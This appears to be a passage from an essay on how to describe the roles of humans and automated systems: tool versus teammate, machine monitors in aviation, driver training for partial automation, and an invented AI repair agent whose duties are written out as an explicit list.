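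Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales and argues that a good design can score high on both, so he isn't asking for less automation. A digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to photograph and can change any setting. For more complicated systems, he and the engineer Mica Endsley suggest that users first see a preview of what the system will do, then choose and start the action, then manage it while it runs. For the sales manager whose agent sent out the older of two price lists, a preview that named the file would have shown the mistake before the agent wrote any messages.

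The tool analogy makes clear who is responsible for the result, but it is less convincing about who acts. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, points out that conventional software waits for a person to start it and gives predictable results, while AI systems can start actions themselves and their output is uncertain. Xu therefore describes AI as "tool + collaborator", with people keeping the leadership and the final authority.

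Predictability also makes it fair to hold users responsible. Shneiderman wants to give people predictable, controllable devices "for which they can take responsibility". If a company calls an unpredictable agent a tool, users become responsible for behavior they can't predict, and could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Supporters of "teammate" reply that Shneiderman's side requires too much of a machine teammate. According to McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, critics of the tool camp think it confuses a machine that works as a teammate of humans with one that is as capable as a human teammate. Groom and Nass's strict definition requires teammates to share goals and mental models, put the group's needs before their own and trust each other. Less demanding definitions require only that a machine can act within its own area, respond to new problems and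 coordinate with others.

A working dog is a much better model than a human teammate for a machine with one excellent ability and little judgement about anything else. A dog that searches airport luggage for explosives can't discuss security policy and sometimes reacts to a harmless bag, but it is a valuable member of the team because it can smell things its handler can't. The handler also knows that the dog's job is to search, and that the handler's own job is to watch the dog and decide what to do about the bag. Nobody expects the dog to explain its mistakes.

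This reply answers the objection that "teammate" makes designers imitate people. It deals less well with responsibility, because office workers who hear "teammate" are unlikely to think of a dog. Wiles and colleagues found some evidence that, in firms that already list AI on their organisation charts, people checked less carefully when an AI was called an employee.

Evidence on how well people and machines perform together cannot settle the dispute either. McCarthy cites a study in which chemists predicted the properties of compounds correctly about 66 per cent of the time and a machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided what data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. But Tong reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, while they do better together when creating content. These results depend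 on the task and on how people and machines divide it, and would presumably be much the same whatever anyone called the machine.

McCarthy himself finds "teammate" the more useful idea for designers, partly because research on teams raises good questions, such as when a machine should interrupt. He adds that people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, so designers should assume that users will see an AI as a teammate whatever its label. If he is right, the two sides could compromise. Designers could study good teammates while building the system, and the company could still describe it to users as a tool they have to check.

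### Let the machine do the watching

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, noticed that papers on automation tended to state, almost as a matter of duty, that the machine should do the controlling while the human monitors, and that humans are bad at monitoring. They accepted both statements, but together these give humans a job they do badly, and the obvious alternative is to swap the roles. In a later paper, Wiener argued that designers should reconsider using humans as monitors and give them a more active role in control again, with computers to support their decisions.

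Wiener and Curry's best example of a machine monitor is the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. It became mandatory in the United States in 1974, and they report a dramatic fall in such accidents afterwards. Pilots complained about its frequent false alarms, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance.

A machine monitor can still fail, because the person has to take its warnings seriously. On one landing approach that Wiener and Curry describe, the system warned three times that something was wrong. The copilot didn't make the required callouts about speed and descent, so the machine did the first officer's monitoring job better than the copilot. The captain landed anyway, 61 knots too fast and halfway down the runway, and ran off the end. In another case, at Denver, a crew believed a false stall warning just as the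 nose was about to lift, abandoned the takeoff and wrecked the aircraft. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, but it would have been dangerous to assume that this was another.

People may also stop watching for themselves once a machine does it. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes a crew in 1988 who chatted before takeoff and forgot to set the wing flaps. The warning system that should have caught the mistake wasn't working, and 14 people died. One crash can't show that the crew would have been more careful without a warning system. But the paper also cites a study in which reversing cameras helped drivers avoid only stationary targets behind the car. Drivers may look at the screen instead of over their shoulders, and so miss a child running in from the side.

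Automatic emergency braking seems less likely to have this effect. As Abbink points out in de Winter and colleagues' debate, it brakes only at the last possible moment, perhaps 0.8 seconds before a collision, and no driver holds down the accelerator and trusts it to keep the car safe. People have little reason to rely on a backup that feels like a near miss each time it works, and more reason to rely on one that sounds a pleasant chime well ahead of time.

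A spelling checker, the most familiar machine monitor, shows the limits of the arrangement even when little is at stake. A simple checker won't flag "form" where the writer meant "from", so the writer still has to proofread the page. The larger drawback is that the person still has to do the work. Someone who wants an agent to answer 200 emails gains very little from a program that only checks her replies. Reversing the roles makes most sense for work that people want or need to keep doing themselves.

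### Stating the duties outright

A company can tell users what the system does, when it stops, what they have to watch and who is responsible for the result, instead of looking for a better analogy. The simplest versions are slogans, such as AAA's advice, printed by the Record Herald, that drivers should never rely on driving assistance and should act as if the car did not have it. A driver who followed this literally would do all the steering herself and have no reason to switch the system on. The advice also doesn't tell her where to look.

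Casner and Hutchins propose something more specific, a minimum set of things that every driver of a partly automated car should know. It covers the machine, the driver and the changed task, and includes the following:

- which parts of driving each function takes over, and how to tell which functions are on;
- how the car can switch a function on or off by itself;
- which cameras and sensors the functions depend on, and what can block them, such as mud, a bumper sticker or a mattress on the roof;
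- that some situations in which a function will fail are unknown even to its engineers, and that a software update can change how the car behaves;
- that attention drops off within about 15 to 20 minutes, and that people overestimate how well they can take over;
- that the driver will probably be held responsible for whatever happens;
- that it is best to decide when to use the automation before getting into the car.

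The last point is useful because a driver's instinct can be wrong. A drowsy driver may think it sensible to let the car steer, but with less to do she is likely to become drowsier. Casner and Hutchins advise drivers not to use the system when their attention is already fading.

Casner and Hutchins base their hopes on aviation, where manuals alone did not solve the problem. The operations manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, and the one for an Airbus A320 has about 2,700. Advanced autopilots spread to roughly half the airline fleet between 1983 and 1996, but the US crash rate did not change. It reached its present low level around the time airlines began teaching pilots about automation and about their own limits as monitors. Casner and Hutchins give this training much of the credit. The timing fits their explanation, but other things were improving too, and pilots are required to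 attend training, while drivers are not.

### Does instruction last?

Instruction can clearly improve what people know in the short term. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's drivers learned the basic rule, and Gaspar's well-taught group knew most of the limits of cruise control. How long this lasts is less certain. Casner and Hutchins cite two studies in which even simple introductory advice had lasting effects on how people saw and used automation. But Victor's half-hour class didn't prevent crashes soon afterwards, and drivers in the two-month study that Singer and Jenness describe tended to forget the limits they never encountered.

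Experience can also teach people about a system's limits. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) reports on a study that recruited 39 people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved over the first six months, mostly because they learned what the system couldn't do. Part of the improvement may come from the study itself. *Mapping the Quality of Drivers’ Mental Models to Safety and Performance* mentions that the owners filled in questionnaires every month, and answering questions about a system's limits may lead people to look out for them.

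However, everyday driving rarely exposes the more unusual limits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* tested drivers in difficult simulated situations over four sessions. Drivers' understanding kept improving, both in the group that met only routine difficulties and in the group that also met rare ones. A simulator can safely show people rare failures, but most owners will never use one.

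Most drivers don't seek out formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). The researchers lent people a car for a 107-mile drive and left training materials in it without telling them to use any. Half had a video they could watch while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route, and more than 80 per cent of that group completed most or all of them. People who know they are in a study may be more diligent than new owners, and the researchers didn't test whether the lessons worked. But unlike a manual, a lesson given during the drive can describe a limit of the automation just before the driver reaches it.

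### A copilot rewritten as a list

Suppose a company that manages rented flats buys an AI agent to deal with repairs. The vendor describes it as "your repairs copilot, handling tenants' requests while you stay in charge". Dana, the property manager, could reasonably conclude that it will tell her about anything serious. An explicit statement of duties might look like this, with invented details:

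- The agent reads new messages in the repairs inbox every 15 minutes, day and night. It does not read texts or listen to voicemail.
- It books a contractor from your approved list for any job quoted at $300 or less, and tells the tenant when to expect them.
- It stops and emails you if the quote is higher or nobody is free within three days. If you don't reply, the job waits.
- It does not check whether the contractor came or whether the repair worked.
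- It is meant to phone you about emergencies such as a smell of gas. In tests it recognised 46 out of 50.
- You must read every new message yourself, twice a day, to look for emergencies it has missed.
- You can cancel a booking until 5 p.m. the day before. The pause button stops new bookings but does not cancel existing ones.
- The company answers to tenants for every repair. Dana is responsible for the checks on this list, and Luis does them when she is away.

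The vendor's sentence put Dana in charge, which answered only one of the four role questions. The list answers all four and corrects some guesses that users might make from the word "copilot". A human colleague would mention that the plumber never turned up, and would try again if Dana didn't answer an email about a broken boiler, so Dana might expect a copilot to do the same.

The list will not make Dana do her part. Suppose tenants send 200 messages a week, and one of them is an emergency. The agent misses 8 per cent of emergencies, or about one every 12 weeks. To catch it, Dana has to read about 2,500 messages, nearly all of which the agent has handled well. Few people would still be reading carefully by the second month, and a better description of the task wouldn't change that.

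But writing the duty down lets the company see that it is a bad one before a tenant gets hurt. The company could set up a phone line, answered by a person, for gas, fire or flooding, and print the number at the top of every message the agent sends. It could also have a second program search the inbox for words such as "gas" and "smoke", and accept some false alarms. Dana would then have fewer messages to read, with a better reason to read each one. While the agent was just called her copilot, nobody had to work out how many messages she would need to read to stay in charge.
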